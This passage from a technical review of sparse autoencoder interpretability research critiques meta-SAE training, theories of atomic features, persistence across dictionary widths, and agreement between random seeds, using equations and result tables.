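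One of the researchers who had described absorption disagreed with the plan. The researcher thought it relied even more heavily on sparsity and on a single decomposition, when the data might not have one. They preferred several layers of decomposition, or different decompositions for different purposes.

In *MetaSAEs* (April 2026), the independent researcher Matthew Levinson tried the adversarial approach on GPT-2 Large. The primary SAE has 20,480 latents with an L0 of 64, and the much smaller meta-SAE has an average of eight active meta-latents. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction $d_i$, the penalty on latent $i$ is

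$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the primary SAE's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{primary}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of latents and $\lambda_2$ is the weight of the penalty. A direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly has a penalty of 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length 1, the penalty is 0.64 if the meta-SAE misses 45% of the squared length, and 0.37 if it misses everything. A smaller $\sigma^2$ concentrates the pressure on the directions that are easiest to rebuild.

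Training alternates between two phases:

1. For ten steps, the primary SAE learns from model activations and the penalty, while the meta-SAE stays frozen.
2. For five steps, the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the primary SAE's current decoder directions.

In the primary phase, gradients flow into $d_i$ but not through the meta-SAE, so $\hat{d}_i$ counts as a constant. Differentiating the penalty shows that it moves each direction by an amount proportional to

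$$\frac{2\lambda_2}{n\sigma^2}\,p_i\,(d_i-\hat{d}_i)$$

The vector $d_i - \hat{d}_i$ is the part of $d_i$ that the meta-SAE failed to rebuild. The penalty therefore strengthens what is specific to a latent relative to what it shares with others. For the Einstein latent, it would push the direction away from "science" and "German". The meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions, and the cycle repeats.

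### Results on GPT-2 Large

Levinson's main measure is how often latents are active together. For latents $i$ and $j$, let $N_i$ and $N_j$ be the numbers of tokens on which each is active, $N_{ij}$ the number on which both are, and $T$ the total. The phi coefficient is the correlation between the two:

$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{T N_{ij} - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i(T-N_i)\,N_j(T-N_j)}}$$

Levinson averages its absolute value over all 209 million pairs and compares this average with the one for an SAE trained alone. Each cell below gives the change in the average, then the change in reconstruction error.

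| Penalty weight $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% / +2.0% | −3.8% / +3.5% | −3.5% / +1.8% |
| 0.3 | −1.5% / +5.5% | **−7.5% / +9.3%** | −4.4% / +5.7% |
| 1.0 | +3.8% / +13.1% | +2.8% / +19.6% | +2.6% / +13.5% |

The best setting reduced co-occurrence by 7.5% and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone. Joint training with the penalty set to zero had no systematic effect, so these changes came from the penalty.

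At the highest weight, co-occurrence rose instead of falling, although the paper's discussion describes the effect as growing steadily with the weight. Levinson attributes the rise to too strong a penalty, which forces directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. That is plausible, but it also means that the penalty can't distinguish useful shared structure from harmful blending.

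Co-occurrence is a questionable measure of atomicity. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the nine combined latents have an average absolute phi of 0.125, while the six separate ones have 0.2, because an object that is blue can't also be red. Absorption has a similar effect. At the frequencies in the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, phi between the general and specific latents is about −0.11 with full absorption and 0.40 without it, so removing absorption from the "lion" latent would raise this measure. Levinson recognises that splitting a latent could move the average either way, but argues that slight blending across many pairs mostly determines the average in a large dictionary.

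The other main result is a 7.6% rise in the average explanation score, from 0.230 to 0.248. To compute the score, a language model describes a latent, and a judge model uses the description to try to tell real examples from altered ones. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. If the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the judge's accuracy rose from about 61.5% to 62.4%. Levinson matched the latents of the two SAEs by decoder direction, and the jointly trained latent scored higher in 51.6% of the 20,456 pairs.

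With so many pairs, even this small difference is highly statistically significant. But all the pairs come from one jointly trained SAE and one ordinary SAE, so the test can't show that another training run would give the same gain.

### Splitting the word "too"

Levinson's clearest example is the word "too", which can mean "excessively" or "also". The ordinary SAE has one latent for both meanings, with an explanation score of 0.727. The jointly trained SAE has two latents. One responds to "too" meaning "excessively" in contexts of regret or limitation and scores 0.681. The other responds to "too" at the end of sentences such as "me too" and scores 0.174.

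The split makes sense, but both new latents score lower than the original. *MetaSAEs* justifies the explanation score by arguing that blended latents should be hard to describe, but here the blended latent was the easiest to describe. Its description covers only the "excessively" sense, so it may have scored high because the test examples contained few cases of the other sense. The word "let" gives a similar result. One latent with a score of 0.641 splits into latents for suggestions (0.646), changes of topic (0.273) and permission (0.497).

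The results on Gemma 2 9B are more tentative, since Levinson stopped the comparison runs before the SAEs had fully converged. Co-occurrence changed little and in mixed directions, except at the highest penalty weight, where it again rose substantially. The setting that had done best on GPT-2 Large was the only one of six with a clear gain in explanation score, 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 latents, but its reconstruction error rose by 8.2%. It is encouraging that the same setting did best on both models, though there was a one in six chance of that happening by luck.

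Some of the Gemma examples are more convincing than the "too" example. A latent that mixed baked cookies with browser cookies split into three, one for food and two for web privacy, and two of the three scored higher than the original. Another new latent separated Adobe Flash from the general word "flash" and scored 0.725, compared with 0.602 for the original latent.

### Is the gain 7.5% or 2%?

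The ordinary SAE used as the baseline on GPT-2 Large had an average absolute phi of 2.27 thousandths. Levinson also trained four independent SAEs without the penalty to measure variation between runs. They averaged 2.15 thousandths, with a variation of only about 0.01. The best jointly trained SAE averaged about 2.10 thousandths, which is 7.5% below the baseline but only 2.3% below the average of the four. The other eight penalty settings would all be worse than that average.

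The baseline differs from the other four SAEs by 0.12, about twelve times the reported variation, so the random seed is unlikely to explain the gap. The evaluations may have differed. *MetaSAEs* doesn't specify whether the four SAEs were tested on the same 35 million tokens as the baseline, or with the same procedure for deciding when a latent counts as active.

Either could matter. Each pair's phi has a sampling error of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling. The error is about 0.17 thousandths with 35 million tokens and 0.45 with 5 million, so a test on fewer tokens would give a higher average. The 7.5% could still be right if the four SAEs were tested differently from the other two. If all six were tested the same way, 2% is the better estimate, and even that comes from the best of nine settings. Training several SAEs with the penalty and several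 without it, then testing them all on the same tokens, would resolve this.

### Separating senses and decomposing Einstein

Even if the gain were reliable, the penalty might not be doing what Bussmann intended. The "too" latent is active for either of two senses of the word, and separating them makes a latent more monosemantic. The Einstein latent combines science, fame and Germany at the same time, so decomposing it would instead make the dictionary more atomic.

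The new "too" latents may even be more composite than the old one. Like the narrower "talk" latents, each seems to combine a word with a particular use of it. Ordinary feature splitting in larger dictionaries also replaces broad latents with narrower ones, without any training penalty.

None of Levinson's published examples shows the shared parts of a latent like Einstein moving to more general latents. It isn't clear that this would always be desirable, since Levinson accepts that a separate latent for Einstein may be justified. Even so, the penalty applies to any direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild. Levinson doesn't report training a new meta-SAE on each finished dictionary, which would show whether the penalty has made the directions harder to decompose, or running the first-letter test for absorption, which would show whether latents like "lion" have lost their spelling component.

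## Tests of the view that larger dictionaries recover stable atoms

Leask and colleagues concluded from their GPT-2 dictionaries that small SAEs miss features and large ones combine them, so no size gives canonical units. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued nearly the opposite. In their theory, atomic features exist, and larger SAEs find more of them as long as enough latents can be active at once.

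### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The theory starts from one assumption, that a model's representation $f(x)$ of an input $x$ is a sum of $M$ fixed directions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i = Az(x)$$

The strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them differ from zero on any input. The directions $a_i$ have length 1 and must also be well separated. For some constant $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries,

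$$\|Av\| \geq \gamma\,\|v\|$$

The difference between two lists with $K$ active features has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Two different lists therefore never give the same representation, so one can in principle recover the features from the representation, even if $M$ is far larger than the number of dimensions.

Now suppose that another well-separated dictionary, with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active at a time, also rebuilds every representation exactly. Peng and colleagues proved that it must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, if any one of these conditions holds:

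- $m = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$

An exact description therefore needs at least as many active entries as the description in atoms, and on some inputs a smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many. The paper compares this to inventing the word "sidewalktree" because one sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word saves effort there, but mentioning a tree somewhere else takes a second word, "nosidewalk", so the vocabulary is no smaller and the description is longer.

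The theorem needs a richness condition. For every set of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that use only those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all those inputs. Coloured shapes fail this condition because, with $K = 2$, it would require an object that is both blue and red and has no shape. This is why nine combined latents could describe the shapes with one active latent instead of two, and why the colour and shape directions weren't unique. Many features of language also exclude or imply each other, so the theorem describes an idealised case. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove atoms exist, and that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

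The separation condition also restricts which rivals the theorem considers. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" fails it whenever two or more latents can be active, because

$$c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}} - \sqrt{2}\,d_{\text{blue square}} = 0$$

SAE training doesn't impose this condition, so a real SAE can learn all three.

### Which atoms a small dictionary finds

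Real SAEs are probably smaller than $M$, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The paper's second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition. Atoms must sometimes occur without each other, since nothing could separate two that always appear together.

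If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers only a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 and about 360 for one of 131,072. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

The theorem also assumes that training brings the error within a constant factor of the lowest possible for that size and sparsity. This assumption can fail, as it did when Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with the right size and sparsity and it found only 3 of 3,200 synthetic features.

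### Persistence across widths and training data

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 to 128.

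They call a latent's direction persistent if one-to-one matching pairs it with a direction in every larger SAE at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table also gives the share of directions with a match in a second Gemini SAE with the same width but a different random seed.

| Width | Active latents | Gemini: matched across seeds | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
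| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The result at width 4,096 is impressive because each persistent direction had a match in all five larger SAEs. If larger dictionaries simply replaced broad latents with narrower ones, few directions should have that many matches. Matching latents by their activations on text instead gives similar figures, 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

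At width 32,768, the share is lower even though only two larger SAEs remain. Changing only the seed leaves 45.5% of the Gemini directions unmatched, so much of the loss at this width probably comes from randomness in training rather than from splitting. The number of persistent Gemini directions still rises with width, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts.

Common latents were also more likely to persist. At the three widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. This fits the recovery principle, but common latents also get more training examples, which could make them more stable even if they are not atoms.

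A second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common in both. At width 16,384, between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five training sets. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%. This is a weak baseline, because principal components must be at right angles to each other and can rotate freely when several directions have similar variance. Eight of the ten pairs of training sets also shared some texts, so the two pairs that did not, such as Wikipedia-based text against other sources, are the fairer test.

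Some latents even recur across models. At width 131,072, about 11,000 Gemini latents had a Nemotron counterpart with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with at least 0.5. The looser matches include latents for trade tariffs (0.65) and for half-angle identities in trigonometry (0.58). The 11,000 are only 8% of each dictionary, but two models from different companies wouldn't produce such pairs by accident.

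### Why parent latents vanish and return

The third prediction is that a large enough SAE will have latents for both a general "parent" feature and its more specific "children". Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each category they chose the single latent that detected it best, then scored that latent on separate examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072.

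The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" got worse before it got better. This table shows how many words in four groups activated the best "a" latent at three widths:

| Width | Active latents | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

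At width 2,048, most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words activated separate latents instead of a shared one. The directions of these latents were mixtures: the "ab" latent's direction, for example, was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The decoder still contained the general feature, but no latent was active for the whole group.

The paper explains this using the example of a pet that is either a cat or a dog. With one latent, the SAE learns mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent is active for both animals. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so the general latent disappears. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

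The last step doesn't follow from width alone. If every strength is 1, the two combined latents reconstruct both animals exactly with one active latent per animal, while separate latents would need two. Separating "pet" from "cat" improves reconstruction only if their strengths vary independently, because a combined latent fixes their ratio. The SAE's sparsity constraint must also allow the extra active latent. The hierarchical version of the recovery theorem assumes both conditions.

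The number of active latents matters as much as dictionary size. In the main experiment, the parent latent returned at the widths where the number of active latents had risen to 128. When Peng and colleagues retrained three of the smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents.

If so, the many composed latents in GPT-2 dictionaries could result from tight sparsity, and Leask and colleagues' conclusion could hold for their SAEs but not for SAEs in general. But nobody knows the correct $K$ for a language model. Without an independent way to measure it, a defender of the theory could blame any composed latent on the wrong sparsity setting.

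### One firing pattern, several directions

Hierarchies create a further problem, which directly affects meta-SAEs. Suppose a child feature $j$ is active only when its parent $i$ is. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

The right-hand side subtracts $\lambda$ times the parent's direction from the child's direction and compensates by activating the parent more strongly. If $\lambda$ is positive, both latents stay active on exactly the same inputs. A negative $\lambda$ gives feature absorption, and the latents still stay active on the same inputs as long as the parent's activation remains above zero.

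For example, let "animal" have direction $p$ and "lion" have direction $q$, at right angles and both with strength 1. After rescaling the child's direction to length 1, three of the possible dictionaries are:

| $\lambda$ | Child's direction before rescaling | Parent's activation | Child's similarity with "animal" | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $q + 0.5p$ | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| 0 | $q$ | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
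| 0.5 | $q - 0.5p$ | 1.5 | −0.45 | 2.62 |

All three reconstruct the activation exactly with two active latents, so a TopK SAE's loss is the same for each. An L1 penalty is lowest for the first, in which the lion latent contains some of "animal".

In a meta-SAE, a meta-latent for "animal" would be active on the first lion latent but not on the second. The meta-SAE couldn't use it to represent the third, because meta-latent activations can't be negative. The answer to whether "lion" contains "animal" would thus differ across the three dictionaries, although their latents are active on the same text. A decomposition of decoder directions can therefore reflect an arbitrary choice made during training, even when the reconstruction is perfect.

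Tests based on cosine similarity have the same weakness. The first and third lion directions have a similarity of only 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would count them as different latents. The persistence figures for directions may therefore be too low. Accordingly, the hierarchical theorem guarantees only that an SAE recovers when parents and children are active, not that it recovers their directions.

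Latents can also have similar directions but different firing patterns. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one mostly for "the" and the other for possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. In the test sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either direction at positions where neither latent was active changed the model's output in nearly the same way. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Across the SAEs they examined, about 21.5% of latent pairs with similar decoder directions were active at largely separate positions.

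A meta-SAE would decompose the two latents into much the same parts, and its output would not show that one depends on possessives. Anyone who infers composition from decoder directions should therefore also check when the latents are active. If a general latent is active alongside a specific one, the dictionary represents the general feature separately, regardless of what the specific latent's direction contains.

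### Molecules and meta-latents

Peng and colleagues use "molecule" for a learned direction that is a sum of several atoms. They treat the latents of the 131,072-wide Gemini SAE as stand-ins for atoms and write the latents of smaller SAEs as sums of them. This reverses Leask and colleagues' approach, which wrote the latents of a large SAE as sums of coarser directions.

Their main example is a latent in the 4,096-wide SAE that responds to mathematical transforms, but also to "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", a question about the Transformers toys and films. They rebuilt its direction by repeatedly adding whichever of the 131,072 directions best matched what was still missing, and stopped once the squared error fell below 0.05. This took 17 terms. The five with the largest positive weights were:

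- the word "transform" (0.68)
- the Transformers franchise (0.20)
- the idea of change (0.17)
- electrical transformers (0.16)
- sequences of geometric or matrix transformations (0.06)

The reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original, far better than the roughly 0.74 estimated for a typical latent in the GPT-2 meta-SAE. The comparison favors the molecule because its reconstruction uses 17 terms from 131,072 candidates and allows negative weights, while the meta-SAE uses about four non-negative terms from 2,304. But the larger number of candidates doesn't fully explain the fit. By a rough calculation, 17 terms chosen from 131,072 evenly spread random directions would explain only about 10% of a random target's squared length, compared with 95% here.

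The "transform" latent is more like Levinson's latent for "too", which merged different senses of a word, than the Einstein latent, whose parts all apply at once. In the largest SAE, the question about Autobots activates the franchise latent and hardly activates the others. The paper uses "molecule" for both kinds of latent, but separating the senses of "transform" makes the dictionary more monosemantic, while splitting "pet and cat" would make it more atomic.

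The components of the direction also poorly predict when the latent is active. "Change" is one of the largest, but many texts that activate the "change" latent in the big SAE don't activate the "transform" latent in the small SAE at all.

Both kinds of decomposition can work on the same pair of dictionaries, because one vector can be both the average of a group of latents and a part they share, as with the "scientist" vector. A good fit in either direction therefore can't show which dictionary contains the more basic units.

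The two views make different predictions about very large SAEs with looser sparsity. If such SAEs recover atoms, their latents should share fewer components and be harder for a meta-SAE to decompose. The prefix latents provide some evidence for this. The median cosine similarity between 22 directions for "a" words fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, while the number of active latents doubled. However, Bussmann and colleagues found that wider BatchTopK dictionaries were easier for a meta-SAE to decompose when the L0 stayed the same. Peng and colleagues could reply that the wider dictionaries needed a higher L0.

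Training meta-SAEs on dictionaries that vary in width and sparsity independently would test the view that larger dictionaries recover stable atoms. If that view is right, the meta-SAE's score should fall towards that of random directions with the same covariance as the activations. If the score stayed well above that level at every reasonable sparsity, the case that large dictionaries contain composed latents would be much stronger.

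Firing patterns would help interpret the result. In the largest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. In each pair, the parent is active on most of the texts that activate the child. If "jazz" appeared as a meta-SAE component of the Coltrane direction, it could be a leftover of the kind the $\lambda$ identity allows, since the SAE already has an active latent for jazz. A shared component with no active latent of its own would be better evidence that the SAE has merged two features.

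### Agreement between random seeds

If SAEs recover atoms, two training runs on the same data should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

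By this test, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. The proportion of latents with a counterpart rose only slowly with more runs. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would have none however many runs were added.

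The unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were very easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could tell which passages activated the latent 86.5% of the time, yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale" and that SAE latents are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the model's true features.

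The setups differ in several ways that affect agreement:

| | Peng and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the SAE | one vector per text | one vector per token |
| Models | two embedding models | Llama 3 8B, Pythia-160M and others |
| Test of a match | decoder only | encoder and decoder |
| Agreement across seeds at width 32,768 | 54.5% (Gemini) | 42% (Pythia) |

The stricter test may explain part of the gap, though encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement rose as training continued. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain the 94% match between small GPT-2 SAEs.

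In both papers, the fraction of latents that are shared falls as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues emphasise the number of shared latents instead, which for Gemini rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 across the three widths they tested with new seeds. The number of stable latents and the proportion of unstable ones can both increase with width. The theory accounts for the growing number of stable latents. It is also consistent with the growing proportion of unstable ones, because its guarantees cover only the most common atoms, but it doesn't explain why so many of the unstable latents are interpretable.

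The results on sparsity are harder to reconcile. Loosening sparsity brought back the parent latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents reduced agreement between seeds. In the embedding experiments, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 at width 4,096 lowered persistence from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Part of this drop could come from comparing SAEs with different sparsity settings. Still, loosening sparsity doesn't improve every measure, and 128 active latents may be too many for a small dictionary.

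Both embedding models produce one vector for a whole text, whereas the meta-SAE work used the residual stream at individual tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, the 30% figure from Llama is closer to the meta-SAE experiments, although it comes from an MLP layer and a much larger model than GPT-2 Small.

### Other definitions of an atom

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, propose different criteria. They point out that applying any invertible linear transformation to a model's final representation and undoing it in the output weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Such a transformation can change the angles between directions, so ordinary cosine similarity depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They replace it with an inner product weighted by the inverse of the activations' second-moment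 matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which activations are large.

This matters for any result that relies on a cosine threshold of 0.7, and for meta-SAEs, whose training error uses ordinary distance. Training a meta-SAE on rescaled decoder directions would reduce the advantage it gets when those directions are concentrated in a few dimensions. But the argument for this inner product is weaker inside the network, because normalisation layers compute ordinary lengths and so depend on the original coordinates.

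Hu and colleagues require atoms to reconstruct the activations and to be distinct enough that each sparse combination has only one decomposition. If at most $K$ units are active and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two of them, the second requirement holds when

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

"Stability" here means the largest share of the data for which a version of this condition holds, not agreement between training runs. Ordinary SAE latents scored 48.8% for reconstruction and 68.2% for stability. Dictionaries trained on the activations of about 20,000 named entities scored above 99% on both, across three models.

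These scores do not rule out memorisation. A dictionary with one unit per entity would reconstruct everything with $K = 1$. The condition then becomes $\mu < 1$, which any set of distinct directions satisfies. A dictionary that had memorised its data would therefore pass both tests perfectly, even though it represented Einstein as a single unit. The paper reports that good reconstruction requires a dictionary large enough for the amount of data, as one would also expect from memorisation. Its units scored higher for monosemanticity than ordinary latents, but a unit for a memorised entity would be monosemantic too.

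Zhang and Wang define atomic units as those to which an explanation assigns credit without dividing them further, so a latent can be atomic for one kind of explanation and not for another. Their evidence also suggests that an SAE's most prominent latents are not its cleanest. Across more than 600 SAEs, they ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. For the top quarter, a language model given a description of the latent put three passages in the right order of activation 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it remained when they compared latents that were active equally often. The top quarter also had more near-duplicates, with a median of 1.64 times as many similar partners per latent as the average.

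Under the recovery principle, an SAE should recover the most common atoms first. These results don't contradict the theorem, because a latent's share of the activation isn't the same as how often it is active. But they make it risky to treat a latent as an atom just because it is prominent or because a similar direction appears in every larger dictionary.
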